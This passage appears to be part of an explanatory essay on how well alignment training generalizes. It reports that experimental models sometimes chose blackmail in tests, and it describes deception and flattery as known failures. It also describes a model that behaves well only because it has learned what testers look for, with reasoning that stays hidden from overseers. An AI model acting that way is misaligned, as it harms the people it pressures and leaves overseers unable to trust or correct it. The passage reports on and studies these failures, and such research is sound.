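The models' stated values partly matched their behavior. Among the team's experimental models, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution also tended to choose blackmail less often. Yet the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". An agent that had one settled set of values and regarded itself as Claude would have no reason to answer the two questions differently.

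Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's models had become far more capable by then, which counts against the idea that greater capability is enough to make a model's values uniform.

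Alignment training can transfer better when researchers select for transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long-conversation audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The result is still consistent with Lindsey's view that alignment training often transfers poorly, because these methods were the best of many attempts and each targeted a failure that researchers already knew how to measure.

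It may also become harder to tell why a model's behaviour carries over to new settings. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two models could then behave equally well in a new setting, one because it cares about honesty and the other because it has learned what testers look for, and their written reasoning might not show the difference.
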